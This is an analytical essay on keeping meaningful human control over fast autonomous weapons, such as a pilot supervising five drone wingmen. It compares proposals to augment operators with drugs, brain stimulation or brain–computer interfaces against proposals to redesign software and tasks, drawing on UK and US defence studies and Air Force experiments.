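# Augmenting human operators to keep control of weapons at machine speed

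## Human control when weapons and software act in seconds

Armed forces are acquiring weapons, cyber tools and targeting software that sense, select and act faster than a person can follow. Some military researchers propose to keep people in control by enhancing them with drugs, electrical brain stimulation, or devices that link the brain to a computer. Other researchers dispute the proposal, partly because they doubt it would work on trained operators and partly because they disagree about what "control" should mean.

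A fighter pilot flying with five armed drones could have only seconds to judge each target they propose. US Air Force planning, as described in The War Zone's *New Details On The Secretive Air Force Plan*, would put up to five drones under one pilot's limited control. The pilot tells the drones where to fly and what kinds of object to look for, but doesn't steer them, and their software sends back possible targets. If each drone proposes one target every ten seconds, she has two seconds for each, while also flying her own jet and watching for missiles. One of the proposed targets could be a civilian airliner that the software has tagged as a threat. Enemark, in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, warns that a pilot in this position might miss such an error in the rush.

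The formation is still a plan. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot directed a single drone, Anduril's YFQ-44A, by giving broad instructions that its software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks (ExecutiveGov, *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*). The Air Force wants 500 combat-ready drones of this kind by 2032 (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). It awarded the first production contracts in June 2026 but does not expect to choose the final autonomy software until summer 2027 (Defense One, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*).

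Some people expect the pilot to keep up. Major General Joseph Kunkel, then the Air Force's director of force design, said in January 2025 that one pilot had handled more drones in tests and simulations than planners had assumed, and with fairly simple software, because the designers had cut the pilot's workload. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*, which reported his remarks, also quoted Lockheed Martin's chief executive as saying that an F-35 could already control eight drones. However, Kunkel gave no workload figures, and Lockheed Martin has a financial interest in selling its aircraft. Enemark cites the director of Boeing's drone-wingman programme, who acknowledged that the data a drone sends might overload the pilot. The drones' designers hope they will instead help the pilot, and the Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025)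 describes them as a way to give pilots extra seconds before they decide to strike.

### The decision cycle and the loop

Military writers divide the pilot's work on each target into four steps, devised by the US Air Force colonel John Boyd: observe, orient, decide and act. The pilot observes when she notices a new entry on her display. She orients when she works out whether its track looks like an airliner's, what her rules of engagement allow and who else is nearby. She decides to approve, refuse or wait, and acts by pressing a control. Her action changes the situation, so the cycle begins again. Boyd thought whoever completes the cycle faster gains an advantage, because the slower side keeps responding to a situation that has already passed.

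Software shortens some of the four steps more than others. A sensor detects an object and a program labels it almost at once, so when the pilot receives a proposal, the machine has already done the observing and most of the orienting. To check the proposal, she has to do the orienting herself, and nothing in the drone makes her faster at that. Machine speed here means a pace of sensing, selecting and acting that leaves a person too little time to perceive, understand and choose at each step. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Augmentation* (2021), a joint study by British and German defence planners that is not official policy in either country, argues that war increasingly runs at this pace. It cites missiles that cover a mile in a second and cyber operations that travel at the speed of fibre optics.

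Three terms describe a person's place in the cycle. A person is *in the loop* if the system cannot act until that person approves each action. For example, the crew of a Reaper, the remotely piloted drone that the United States and Britain used in Afghanistan and Iraq, decides when to release a missile. A person is *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while that person watches and can stop it. Phalanx, a gun that defends US warships against incoming missiles, can run in this mode because a sailor would have no time to approve each burst. People are *out of the loop* if they take no part once the system is running. The usual example is the Israeli Harpy, a munition that its crew launches towards an area, where it circles until it detects a radar and then dives on it.

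In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, and the first three levels all count as having a person "in the loop". At the first level, a person finds and selects the target and starts the attack. At the second, a program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, a program selects the target and a person only has to approve it. At the fourth, a person supervises and can veto an attack, and the fifth is full autonomy. The pilot with five drones is at the second or third level, depending on whether her display offers her a choice of targets or a yes-or-no question, so a designer could move her from one to the other by changing the screen. Amoroso and Tamburrini would make the first two levels the international default. They would accept the fourth for weapons that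 defend ships, vehicles or sites with people in them, and they reject the fifth altogether.

International talks have produced no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems, and the US military sorts its own weapons mainly by what the operator does in selecting and engaging targets (Congressional Research Service, 2026). *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) reports that the push to put AI into weapons has exposed disagreement even inside the Pentagon about what counts as an autonomous weapon. A commentary in War on the Rocks objects to terms such as "in the loop" because they suggest a continuous oversight that people do not have even over many conventional weapons. The objection has some force, since nobody approves the last seconds of an artillery shell's flight, yet few people would say that the gunner had lost control of it.

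In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine that describes a future move from systems in which a person initiates each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. In the terms above, that is a move from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The two statements are compatible because the official described present practice and the doctrine's new chapter concerns the future.

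Keeping a person in the loop does little good if that person has stopped checking the machine's output. Psychologists use the term *automation bias* for the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. An operator may miss a danger because the machine did not flag it, or may follow a wrong recommendation although other instruments contradict it. Laziness can cause the bias, but Enemark thinks circumstances matter more in combat, where people who cannot keep up with a fast and confusing situation may feel that they have no choice but to trust the software. He suspects that this happened in past incidents with Patriot, a US air defence system, when operators failed to override it after it had wrongly identified friendly aircraft as enemy targets. A pilot who has two seconds to approve each target is in much the same position, because she may not have time to find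 a reason to refuse.

### Augmentation and its three tools

The UK Ministry of Defence and its German partners define *augmentation* as the use of science and technology to improve human performance, temporarily or permanently. They divide it into *optimisation*, which raises performance as far as a person's biological limit without adding new abilities, and *enhancement*, which goes past that limit. The category depends only on the result, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. Laser eye surgery is advanced and permanent, but it is usually optimisation because it gives the patient sight that a healthy human eye can have. Binoculars are a simple device, but they count as enhancement because they extend sight past the biological limit.

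One tool can therefore fall under either heading. The British and German planners give the example of a brain–computer interface, which might make up for the effects of a stroke, help an untrained person do a task, or take a specialist beyond what any specialist could do before. Similarly, a pill that lets an exhausted pilot perform as well as she does when rested optimises her performance, but it would count as enhancement if it made her quicker than she had ever been when rested. The Arms Control Association's *Human Augmentation and Nuclear Risk* notes that "augmentation" has no commonly agreed definition and often means adding a new capability, which the planners would count as enhancement.

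Three tools matter most for operators who supervise machines.

- Stimulant drugs, such as dextroamphetamine and modafinil, help a tired person to stay awake and attentive. Air forces have long given them to aircrew on extended missions.
- Transcranial electrical stimulation passes a weak current through electrodes on the scalp to alter the activity of the brain. Armed forces have mostly tested the direct-current form, tDCS.
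- A brain–computer interface, as *Merging man and machine* describes it, connects the brain, a computer that decodes its signals, and a device that the computer controls. Most present applications let people command artificial limbs by thought, and some designs also send signals back into the brain.

### What makes control meaningful

*Meaningful human control* means that a person has enough information, time and power to intervene that they are answerable for a use of force. Amoroso and Tamburrini credit the British campaign group Article 36 with putting the phrase at the centre of the debate, through papers it circulated from 2013. The group wanted international law to require such control over each individual attack. Many governments quickly took up the phrase. Amoroso and Tamburrini think its vagueness helped, because states could agree on it without first agreeing where automation ends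 and autonomy begins.

The group is easy to confuse with a treaty provision of the same name. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use. Lawyers call this a weapons review. The article applies to weapons of every kind and does not mention meaningful human control.

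In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper, Roff and her co-author Richard Moyes of Article 36 start from the premise that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. They add that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without a clear grasp of the situation, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. The word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" is there to exclude such operators.

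Most accounts agree on four conditions for human control. The operator needs accurate information about the outcome commanders want, how the technology works, and the surroundings it will operate in. She also needs time to act on that information while it is still true, and a way to intervene. Finally, an identifiable person has to be accountable for what follows. Roff and Moyes also ask that the technology be predictable, reliable and transparent, since an operator cannot form accurate expectations of a machine that behaves erratically.

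They write that "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days, and that where a system exceeds human capacity, another system or process may intervene in place of a person. On that reading, a drone with a good automatic cut-off could satisfy the condition while the pilot did nothing. Enemark, by contrast, wants a person to have time to check whether the software has tagged a target correctly, or whether its estimate of the likely damage is sound. The case for augmenting the pilot depends on a reading closer to his, because if an automatic safeguard is enough, the pilot's reaction time matters much less.

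In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for such control. The first, *tracking*, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If a commander would call off a strike because civilians had entered the area, a drone meets this condition only if it too holds back when civilians enter. The second, *tracing*, requires that the system's actions can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Neither condition requires anyone to be watching at the moment of attack, so a well-designed weapon might meet both with nobody at the controls. Having a pilot approve targets might not satisfy either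 condition if she cannot assess those targets.

US policy refers to human judgment instead of control. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, commits the department to designing such weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Control suggests a continuing hold on the weapon, whereas a commander can exercise judgment hours before a launch and then leave the weapon to operate on its own. "Appropriate" allows the amount of judgment to vary with the weapon and the circumstances, but Enemark also reads the word as a limit, because it implies that some forms of human involvement are not good enough. The directive exempts autonomous cyber capabilities, which include some of the fastest systems that the department's operators supervise.

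The directive's wording on human judgment may soon change or become law. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports. The same month, the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

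### Four answers

Military planners, engineers, lawyers and ethicists have proposed four responses to the problem of the pilot and her list. Some would augment her, which the UK Ministry of Defence and its German partners regard as the missing part of human–machine teaming, in which people and machines each do the part of a task they do better. Others would redesign the software and her duties so that she has to do only what an unaugmented person can do well in the time available. Advocates of advance delegation would have commanders set the targets, area, duration and limits beforehand, so that nobody has to decide at the moment of attack. Some ethicists, including Enemark, argue that augmentation would weaken the control its supporters want to preserve.

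## The case for augmenting operators

Supporters of augmentation conclude from the example of the pilot with five drones that armed forces should improve the pilot's abilities. The fullest statement of their view is *Human Augmentation*, the joint British and German study that the UK Ministry of Defence published on 13 May 2021.

The study was written by the UK Ministry of Defence's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre and Germany's Bundeswehr Office for Defence Planning, which had worked on it since 2019 with scientists from the Swedish and Finnish defence research agencies. Dengg, introducing an Austrian armed forces project on human enhancement, notes that the German office took up basic questions about enhancement as early as 2013. The study is not official policy, but according to its disclaimer it represents the view of the two offices, so it carries more weight than the private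 opinion of a few officers.

### How the planners looked ahead to 2050

The UK Ministry of Defence and its partners describe their work as an overview that draws on research, not as a scientific publication. They wrote scenarios for 2050 and asked what each would mean for defence, without doing any experiments.

They began with workshops in which people wrote ideas on sticky notes and grouped them. From these they drew up 35 factors that might influence the future of augmentation, such as cost, religion and military needs. They then examined how the factors affect one another and kept the 14 that seemed to matter most. For each of the 14 they wrote several projections of how it might develop over thirty years. The projections for safety, for instance, ran from complete safety to outright danger. A computer program combined projections that did not contradict each other and sorted the combinations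 into clusters. The planners picked seven clusters and spent a week turning them into stories. Four of the seven seemed most useful for thinking about war:

- In "From high hopes to great concerns", augmentation is highly effective but has side effects, some of them serious. Western countries ban the invasive kinds in the late 2030s for everyone except the armed forces, police and security organisations.
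- In "Dark clouds in the evolution of human enhancement", augmentation is cheap, safe and available to almost everyone, while tension between East and West persists.
- In "Globalised world, national tensions", an engineered virus has killed billions of people. Only augmentation lets anyone survive the infection, and many people cannot afford it.
- In "Competitive arms race", augmentation is effective, safe and accepted. Governments pay for some kinds and reserve others, in secret, for the military.

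For each story, groups of participants listed the opportunities and threats it would create for Finland, Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom, then those countries' strengths and weaknesses in responding to it.

Augmentation works in all four stories, though it may be dangerous or expensive. The method can therefore show planners what might follow if augmentation worked, but it can't show that augmentation will work. Evidence for that has to come from the study's review of the technology.

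### Why they call augmentation the missing part

The argument starts with three pressures on people in war: data, complexity and machine speed. Commanders now receive more data than they can process. Operations spread across more domains, and a small tactical event can have strategic consequences almost at once. The pilot faces all three pressures. She has five streams of information to absorb and very little time for each, and she may start an international crisis if she approves an attack on an airliner.

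The UK Ministry of Defence and its partners do not see this as a reason to remove people from the task. They think war will remain a human endeavour, with people's lives at stake and soldiers needed on the ground afterwards, and that societies will be slow to hand it over to machines. They add that handing it over might save lives in a given war, but could also make wars more likely.

The planners' main reason for augmenting operators is that people still have better general intelligence than machines. When something unforeseen happens, a person has to step in to rescue the mission or avert a crisis. The planners quote a 2015 article, *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, in which Herr expects people to keep a major role at the front for as long as they have an advantage in creativity and judgement. He values their adaptability most in missions that are uncertain and might suddenly go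 wrong. The planners' own example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 overrode a false computer warning of an American missile attack.

If machines are faster and people are better at handling surprises, an armed force needs both. The planners expect the side that combines them most effectively to win future wars, even against an opponent with more advanced technology. *Joint Concept Note 1/18*, an earlier British paper on human–machine teaming, had already described this combination as central to future military advantage. The planners complain that armed forces have focused almost entirely on the machines. Crews routinely monitor and analyse their ships, vehicles and aircraft, yet armed forces know very little about how the people on board perform. The planners propose to treat the person as a "platform" too, with physical, psychological and social performance that can be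 measured and improved.

The planners see the connection between humans and machines as the bottleneck. A single person directing many unmanned systems could have far more effect in combat than one person has today, but only if the interface between them becomes much better. In intelligence and surveillance work, the planners name the interface and the skills of staff as the main current weaknesses. The pilot's drones can look in five places at once, but the pilot has to take in everything they find through one display. The planners see augmentation as a way to increase how much the pilot can take in. They call it the "missing part" of the human–machine puzzle and the "binding agent" between people and machines.

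They say much less about control as lawyers and ethicists use the word, and they measure success by military advantage. They come closest to the legal and ethical sense in a passage on the law of armed conflict. There they suggest that better cognition and situational awareness could help combatants identify legitimate targets, and that more precise targeting could reduce harm to civilians. By this reasoning, an augmented pilot would be more likely to notice the airliner. They acknowledge that other augmentations might have mixed effects. A drug that dulled fear and the desire for revenge might prevent some killings, but it might also dull the empathy that leads soldiers to treat wounded enemies.

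### What they expect of each technology

The UK Ministry of Defence and its partners charted eleven technologies by how far each could transform human performance and how difficult its policy questions are. They also marked how mature each technology was in 2021. Brain interfaces and genetic modification were rated among the most transformative and the least mature, and the planners advise defence ministries to watch both closely and be ready to seize opportunities.

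Some of the planners' most confident advice is about sleep, food and water. Better monitoring could let an armed force tailor all three to each person, which the planners think could bring large gains at low cost and with little ethical risk. They warn against using advanced technology to make up for shortfalls that better sleep would have prevented. Following this advice will help a pilot reach her existing peak performance more often, but it won't raise that peak.

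The planners are less optimistic about drugs. They judge the effects to be modest compared with the potential of genetics and brain interfaces, and they say that side effects often cancel the benefit. Drugs that improve thinking mostly act on simple functions such as alertness and memory and do little for intelligence. There is some evidence that they help people who perform poorly and hinder those who perform well, so they could hinder fighter pilots, who are selected for high performance. They can also improve one function while impairing another, for example by speeding up reactions but reducing the mental flexibility an operator needs to notice when the software's assessment of the situation is wrong.

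The study is not quite consistent about brain stimulation. The main text describes non-invasive stimulation as apparently safe so far, but the technical annex lists side effects ranging from discomfort to seizures and memory loss, and says the long-term effects are unknown. The annex cites several promising experiments, including one on image analysts learning to identify targets, but predicts that stimulation will have only modest effects and be used mainly to treat illness.

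The planners have the highest hopes for brain–computer interfaces. A one-way interface carries information in a single direction and might let the pilot give an order by thinking it. A two-way interface creates a loop of control and feedback, so it might also send the drone's report straight to her brain, bypassing her eyes. By 2021, two-way interfaces had produced limited results in narrow laboratory conditions, and most of the advanced results came from animals. Part of the difficulty is that sensors outside the head can pick up faint signals from the surface of the brain, but capturing complex signals from deeper regions still requires electrodes inside it.

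In their chapter on defence, the planners expect the mental load on military staff to grow, especially on those who command and control operations. In the short term, non-invasive interfaces could measure that load to help headquarters improve their procedures and training. In the longer term, interfaces might link the brains of everyone in a headquarters to give them a shared picture of the battle, and might connect them to AI that helps them make sense of it. The executive summary goes further, saying that brain interfaces linked to machine learning could "rapidly accelerate the speed and quality of decision-making".

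In the technical annex, however, the planners' own specialists do not expect two-way brain–computer interfaces to arrive by 2050, the end of the period they studied. The most ambitious proposal in the chapter on defence, a headquarters whose staff share one picture through their brains, depends on them because its devices would have to write information into the brain as well as read from it. The planners admit that they deliberately weighted the chapter towards opportunities, and that people who write about augmentation tend to exaggerate its potential.

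### American studies of the brain–computer interface

American military writers made similar arguments before 2021, usually with more emphasis on the interface. Cutter (2015), in a paper for the US Air Force's staff college, predicted that by 2040 brain–computer interfaces would be the way to get the most out of people who work with computers. Vahle (2020), in *Opportunities and Implications of Brain-computer Interface Technology*, first listed medical uses, such as treating epilepsy and brain injury, then argued that in some cases the same devices might augment healthy abilities.

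The most careful of these works is *Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a report from the American research organisation RAND. Binnendijk, Marler and Bartels (2020) argue that how well people can manage increasingly complex systems depends largely on the efficiency of the interface, and that a direct connection to the brain could make the interface more efficient. They expect such connections to become more useful as people exchange more information with machines, and faster. This is the British and German argument about the bottleneck, applied to a single technology.

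To test it, they ran a table-top game in July 2018. They first drew on the technical literature to compile a "toolbox" of capabilities that future interfaces might have. They then asked a group of technical and military experts how the toolbox would help in two imagined operations in a city. The experts thought it would speed up communication, give a team a better shared understanding of the situation, and let one operator control several machines at once. They thought direct brain-to-brain communication had the greatest potential but also carried the greatest risk.

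The game was a sensible way to find out what soldiers might want from an interface, but it did not test whether they would get it, because the players received tools that already worked. The players said each tool's value would depend on how faithfully and reliably it performed in combat. Binnendijk and colleagues also found a lack of trust in the technology, especially among infantry, and warned that interfaces could create new points of failure, give an adversary access to new information, or expose the user to outside influence.

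They do describe real devices. In one well-known project, a woman paralysed in all four limbs operated a flight simulator through an implant in her brain. In another, researchers enabled one user to control a swarm of drones. Both are impressive demonstrations of getting commands out of the brain. Neither project measured whether the interface helped a person judge more targets correctly in a given time, which is what the pilot would need. Marler told Breaking Defense (2020) that interfaces had viable practical applications but needed much more work before they became mainstream.

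A study group working for the US Department of Defense was bolder. Emanuel, Walper and colleagues (2019), in *Cyborg Soldier 2050*, spent a year assessing machines that engineers might physically integrate with the human body. They picked out four that they considered technically feasible by 2050 or earlier:

- enhanced eyes
- enhanced hearing
- a suit that restores and controls the movement of muscles
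- a direct link to the brain that carries data both ways

They thought each of the four could improve performance a little beyond the normal human level, but that the brain link would be revolutionary. Soldiers could use it to communicate directly with autonomous systems and one another, and it could help them find and engage targets and speed up attack and defence.

Two groups of government specialists, writing within two years of each other, looked at roughly the same technology over the same period and disagreed about whether it would exist. It is hard to say which is right, because neither forecast rests on a decisive test. Emanuel and colleagues deliberately left out how engineers would build the technology and concentrated on what would happen once they had. They also recommended that the Department of Defense fund basic research to validate such devices before giving them to troops,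 which suggests that they regarded the question as open. Some later writers are more confident. In October 2025 the Belfer Center's *Augmentation Nation* described augmentation technologies, including brain–computer interfaces, as rapidly evolving into "field-ready tools".

### Responsibility as a further argument

All these authors want augmentation mainly because it would make armed forces more effective. Nørgaard and Linden-Vørnle (2021), in *Cyborgs, Neuroweapons, and Network Command*, connect augmentation to responsibility. They argue that military neurotechnology could sharpen a soldier's thinking and also be used to exploit the artificial intelligence in autonomous and robotic weapons.

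Augmenting operators could help with what philosophers call the responsibility gap, the worry that when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, nobody can fairly be held responsible. The commander did not choose the target, the programmer could not have foreseen the situation, and a machine can't be punished. If a person directed the weapon through a neural link, at least one human's decisions would have shaped the attack, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition might be easier to meet.

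The link would not be enough by itself, though. Nørgaard and Linden-Vørnle say that this use of neurotechnology requires a collaborative form of "network command" and a framework of "cyborg ethics" to secure human control and responsibility. In their view, armed forces would have to build control into their organisation and rules. The UK Ministry of Defence and its partners say augmentation could even widen the gap, because a soldier accused of a crime might blame a device or drug that superiors had ordered him to use. Even if the excuse was false, it could raise enough doubt to prevent a conviction. A commander who had ordered the augmentation might also share the liability.

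### Whether augmentation would close the gap in speed

The British and German planners argue persuasively that people can't keep up with machines in some military tasks. To conclude that armed forces should augment people, they also need to show that augmentation would help with the particular part of the task in which people fall behind, and they offer little support for this. The study doesn't measure how long an operator takes to decide, or estimate how much of that time an interface or a drug would save.

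The pilot's two seconds show why the premise matters. If an interface read her approval directly from her brain, she would save the time it takes to press a control. If a more advanced interface also delivered the drone's report to her brain, she would save some of the time she spends reading the display. She would still have to do the orienting, and faster communication with her brain would not obviously shorten that step.

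An augmentation could shorten the checking by improving the pilot's reasoning, but the UK Ministry of Defence and its partners report no evidence yet that biomedical means can produce superhuman cognitive ability. They see more promise in collaboration with artificial intelligence. With the right interface, a person might trigger a calculation or simulation by thought and receive the answer in her mind, which might well be faster. But the computer would then be doing part of the checking, and the pilot would have to decide whether to trust its answer, much as she now has to decide whether to trust the drone. If she accepts the answer because she has no time to do otherwise, the problem of automation bias remains. The Arms Control Association raises a related doubt by asking what Petrov would have done if an implant had connected him to the computer that gave the false warning.

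Timing is also a problem. The planners think artificial intelligence will probably develop faster in the coming decades than it did in the 2010s, but they expect two-way interfaces only after 2050. Weapons will keep getting faster in the meantime. The planners want to keep people involved because people have superior general intelligence, but they qualify this with "for now". Their case for the interface is therefore strongest if machines become much faster than people but remain worse at judgement for the several decades engineers need to finish the interface. This is possible, but the planners give no particular reason to expect it.

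A supporter could reply that this is why research should start early. If brain interfaces take thirty years to develop, a government that waits until it needs them will be thirty years late, and even a small chance of success might justify the cost. I think this is the best argument in the study's favour, and it fits the planners' advice to monitor brain interfaces. It supports a research programme, but it gives an air force no reason to assign five drones to one pilot now on the assumption that augmentation will later enable her to supervise them.

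Some of the help described in these sources could reach pilots much sooner. The planners count augmented-reality displays as a form of augmentation, and mention that the Royal Navy was trying out augmented-reality glasses on the bridges of its frigates to help crews understand their surroundings. Binnendijk and colleagues describe a US Air Force project to build a monitoring system into a pilot's helmet, which would track her mental workload and stress so that her displays could adapt. The glasses change how information reaches the user, and the helmet changes what the machine does when the pilot has too much of it, but neither device makes people think faster.

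## The case for changing the machine and the task instead

Some engineers and military planners would rely on devices like the glasses and the helmet and leave the pilot unaltered. If nobody can check a target in two seconds, they would change what the drones send her, how her cockpit presents it and which jobs she still has to do, until an ordinary trained person can do the remaining work.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018), Joint Concept Note 1/18, presents a version of this view. It was written by the office that later co-wrote the augmentation study, as a guide for the people who plan and equip British forces up to 2035. The ministry wants to keep people involved for safety as well as military advantage, because complex automated systems tend to collapse rather than degrade gradually, and it considers well-placed people the best guard against that.

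### Who does what in the decision cycle

The UK Ministry of Defence divides the work between people and machines at each of Boyd's four steps. It expects machines to dominate observing, because sensors are multiplying and software already recognises many patterns better than people do. People also need software to orient, because they can't sort so much data in time without it. But the ministry thinks it simplistic to assume automation will make understanding easier. An automated system that meets something outside its design either fails outright or requests human help. The request tends to come at the most stressful moment, to a person who hasn't been following events and has no time to work out what is wrong.

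The ministry would let machines make rapid tactical decisions wherever the law allows it and the commander judges that the advantage outweighs the risk. It expects this mainly in simple areas that contain only combatants. People would watch for machines whose interactions drift from what their commanders wanted, and step in when events go beyond what the machines can handle. The machines would carry out broad orders and report back briefly. One sample order sends a machine to a map square to look for enemy units and tells it to report only if it finds them, apart from a status report every three days.

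The UK Ministry of Defence allocates tasks by asking how easily they could be written down as rules. It gives counting, sorting and matching to machines and leaves people to judge context, as when a soldier in a city must tell whether someone holding a gun is a combatant or a child who has picked it up. The ministry warns against automating whatever engineers can and leaving the rest to people, because the resulting system is cheap but fragile.

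Much of that remainder is monitoring, which people do badly. Their attention wanders, their unused skills fade, and they struggle to become alert in a crisis. The ministry quotes the US general Michael Vane on the problem: "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People stay far more engaged when searching for a known object or exploring for anything odd, so the ministry would build operators' work around those tasks. On that advice, a pilot who looks through the drones' pictures for anything that seems wrong would be a better safeguard than one who answers yes-or-no prompts.

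The UK Ministry of Defence also gives rough estimates of how much an operator can manage. A person can hold about seven items in working memory, but only two or three if the items keep changing. In 2016 the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a British government agency, and the company QinetiQ tested how many unmanned systems one operator could handle. Operators coped with four or five at once, provided that none of the systems needed concentrated attention. An operator can keep watching four video feeds from circling drones, but flying one drone through difficult terrain under threat takes all her attention, and she will ignore the others even if she doesn't mean to. Five drones would therefore put the pilot at her limit even without the work of flying her own jet.

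In other trials, an operator could control 80 or more drones if the swarm appeared to her as a single thing. This shows that the limit depends on how many things she must attend to separately, which a designer can change. It doesn't show that she could supervise 80 attacks, because judging 80 targets is much harder than steering a swarm.

### Four changes a designer can make

The simplest change is to send the pilot fewer proposals. A filtering program merges the drones' reports of the same object and removes objects that her rules of engagement would never let her attack. A second program then ranks the rest by urgency, for instance by how soon each could threaten the formation. If four of five proposals are duplicates or can wait, the pilot has ten seconds for the fifth instead of two.

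The pilot gains only if the program set aside the right four. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that software might filter information until one rational choice remains, leaving only the "illusion of a human made decision". If a pilot reads that an object is hostile, closing and in range, but not that it is following a civil air route, she will approve the attack, and the information she has seen will justify her decision. A designer can reduce this danger by listing what the filter removed and ranking doubtful cases higher, though both measures return some of the work to the pilot.

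The software can also present a proposal with its evidence and an estimate of its uncertainty. Instead of labelling an object "hostile", the display might show that it does not answer identification signals but is flying at an airliner's height and speed, and that the software estimates a 60 per cent chance that it is military. The pilot can then go straight to the facts that don't fit. This helps with orienting, because she doesn't have to assemble the comparison herself.

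The percentage is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 60 of every 100 objects scored at 60 per cent really are military. An enemy can try to make the scores misleading. The UK Ministry of Defence describes an experiment in which a program recognised a picture of a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence. After an adversarial program changed the picture's colours in ways no person could see, the first program identified it as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence. A pilot who relied on such scores would have trusted the wrong answer more than the right one. Evidence also takes longer to read than a label. The ministry notes that operators' workload rises when they stop trusting the automation, so a display that shows the software's uncertainty could keep her busier than before.

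Workload changes from minute to minute, so any fixed division of labour will sometimes leave the pilot idle and sometimes overload her. *Adaptive automation* moves tasks between person and machine as the load changes. The UK Ministry of Defence wants systems that monitor the mental workload of commanders and operators, adjust how they present information, and "even take on work where operators become overloaded". It also wants operators to be able to raise the level of automation themselves, so that a pilot could "park" two of her drones on a low-risk search while she dealt with the other three. An alarm would have to call her back to the parked drones early enough for her to orient, decide and act.

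A machine can estimate workload from a person's behaviour, such as slow replies or a growing queue of unanswered prompts. It can also use heart rate, eye movements or, with electrodes in a helmet, the brain's electrical activity. The US Air Force helmet project that Binnendijk and colleagues described takes this approach, reading the brain without altering it. A program would learn which signals accompany overload in a particular pilot. When those signals recurred, it might first hold back routine messages, then take over flying her jet. As the load fell, it would return the tasks one by one with a summary of what she had missed. The brain readings are noisy because clenching the jaw or turning the head can drown out the faint signals that reach the scalp.

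Which tasks the machine takes over matters more for human control than how accurate the sensor is. Taking over the flying gives the pilot more time for targets, but if the machine takes over approving targets, the software decides whom to attack just when the situation is most confused. Designers would therefore have to decide beforehand which tasks the pilot can hand over and which must stay with her, and she would have to keep practising the ones she can hand over. As a warning, the ministry cites Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its crew's skills had faded from lack of practice and they failed to understand what was happening to the aircraft.

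Finally, designers can slow the machine down. Suppose a proper check takes the pilot twenty seconds, so she can do three a minute. Five drones that each propose a target every ten seconds produce thirty proposals a minute. Limiting each drone to one proposal every hundred seconds would reduce the total to the three she can check. A designer could also disable the approval button until the evidence had been on the screen for a set time, make the drones hold fire if she did not answer, or have the software stop automatically when events moved outside expected bounds.

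Financial markets already use automatic stops. The UK Ministry of Defence cites the Flash Crash of May 2010, in which automated trading programs triggered one another and, by its account, temporarily wiped trillions of dollars off US shares in under 36 minutes. It takes the crash as a warning that people cannot restrain such systems without help from other machines. US regulators later reported that an exchange's software had halted trading in a key futures contract for five seconds during the crash, and that prices began to recover once trading resumed. The comparison with war is imperfect because an air force can slow only its own drones, while an exchange can stop every trader at once.

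### The US Air Force's experiments

The US Air Force has tested recommendation software on working officers in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Each sprint brings developers to Las Vegas for two weeks to build tools for air battle managers, the officers who direct other crews' aircraft and weapons during a battle. The Air Force team developing a new battle-management network leads the series. One of its partners, the 711th Human Performance Wing of the Air Force's research laboratory, collected data on the operators' performance and workload, so the published figures come from the Air Force, whose programme they support.

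*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) is the official account of the first experiment, held in April 2025. Four companies and one military team wrote software to work out which actions towards an object, from attack to rescue or resupply, were possible, permitted and desirable. American and Canadian battle managers handled a simulated battle with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. Average decision time fell to a seventh. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people had alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". Because the battle managers always worked without the software first, practice may explain part of the improvement, though probably not most of a sevenfold change.

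In the second experiment, that summer, the software had to choose the best available weapon for each target. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that tools from six companies and a military team responded in under ten seconds and generated thirty times as many options as people working alone. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

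Reports of the gain in speed differ. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) put this at a 400-fold difference per option. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, said recommendations came 16 times faster. The officers may have been timing different things. The gain is large by either figure, but a planner could not work out from these numbers how many minutes the software would save.

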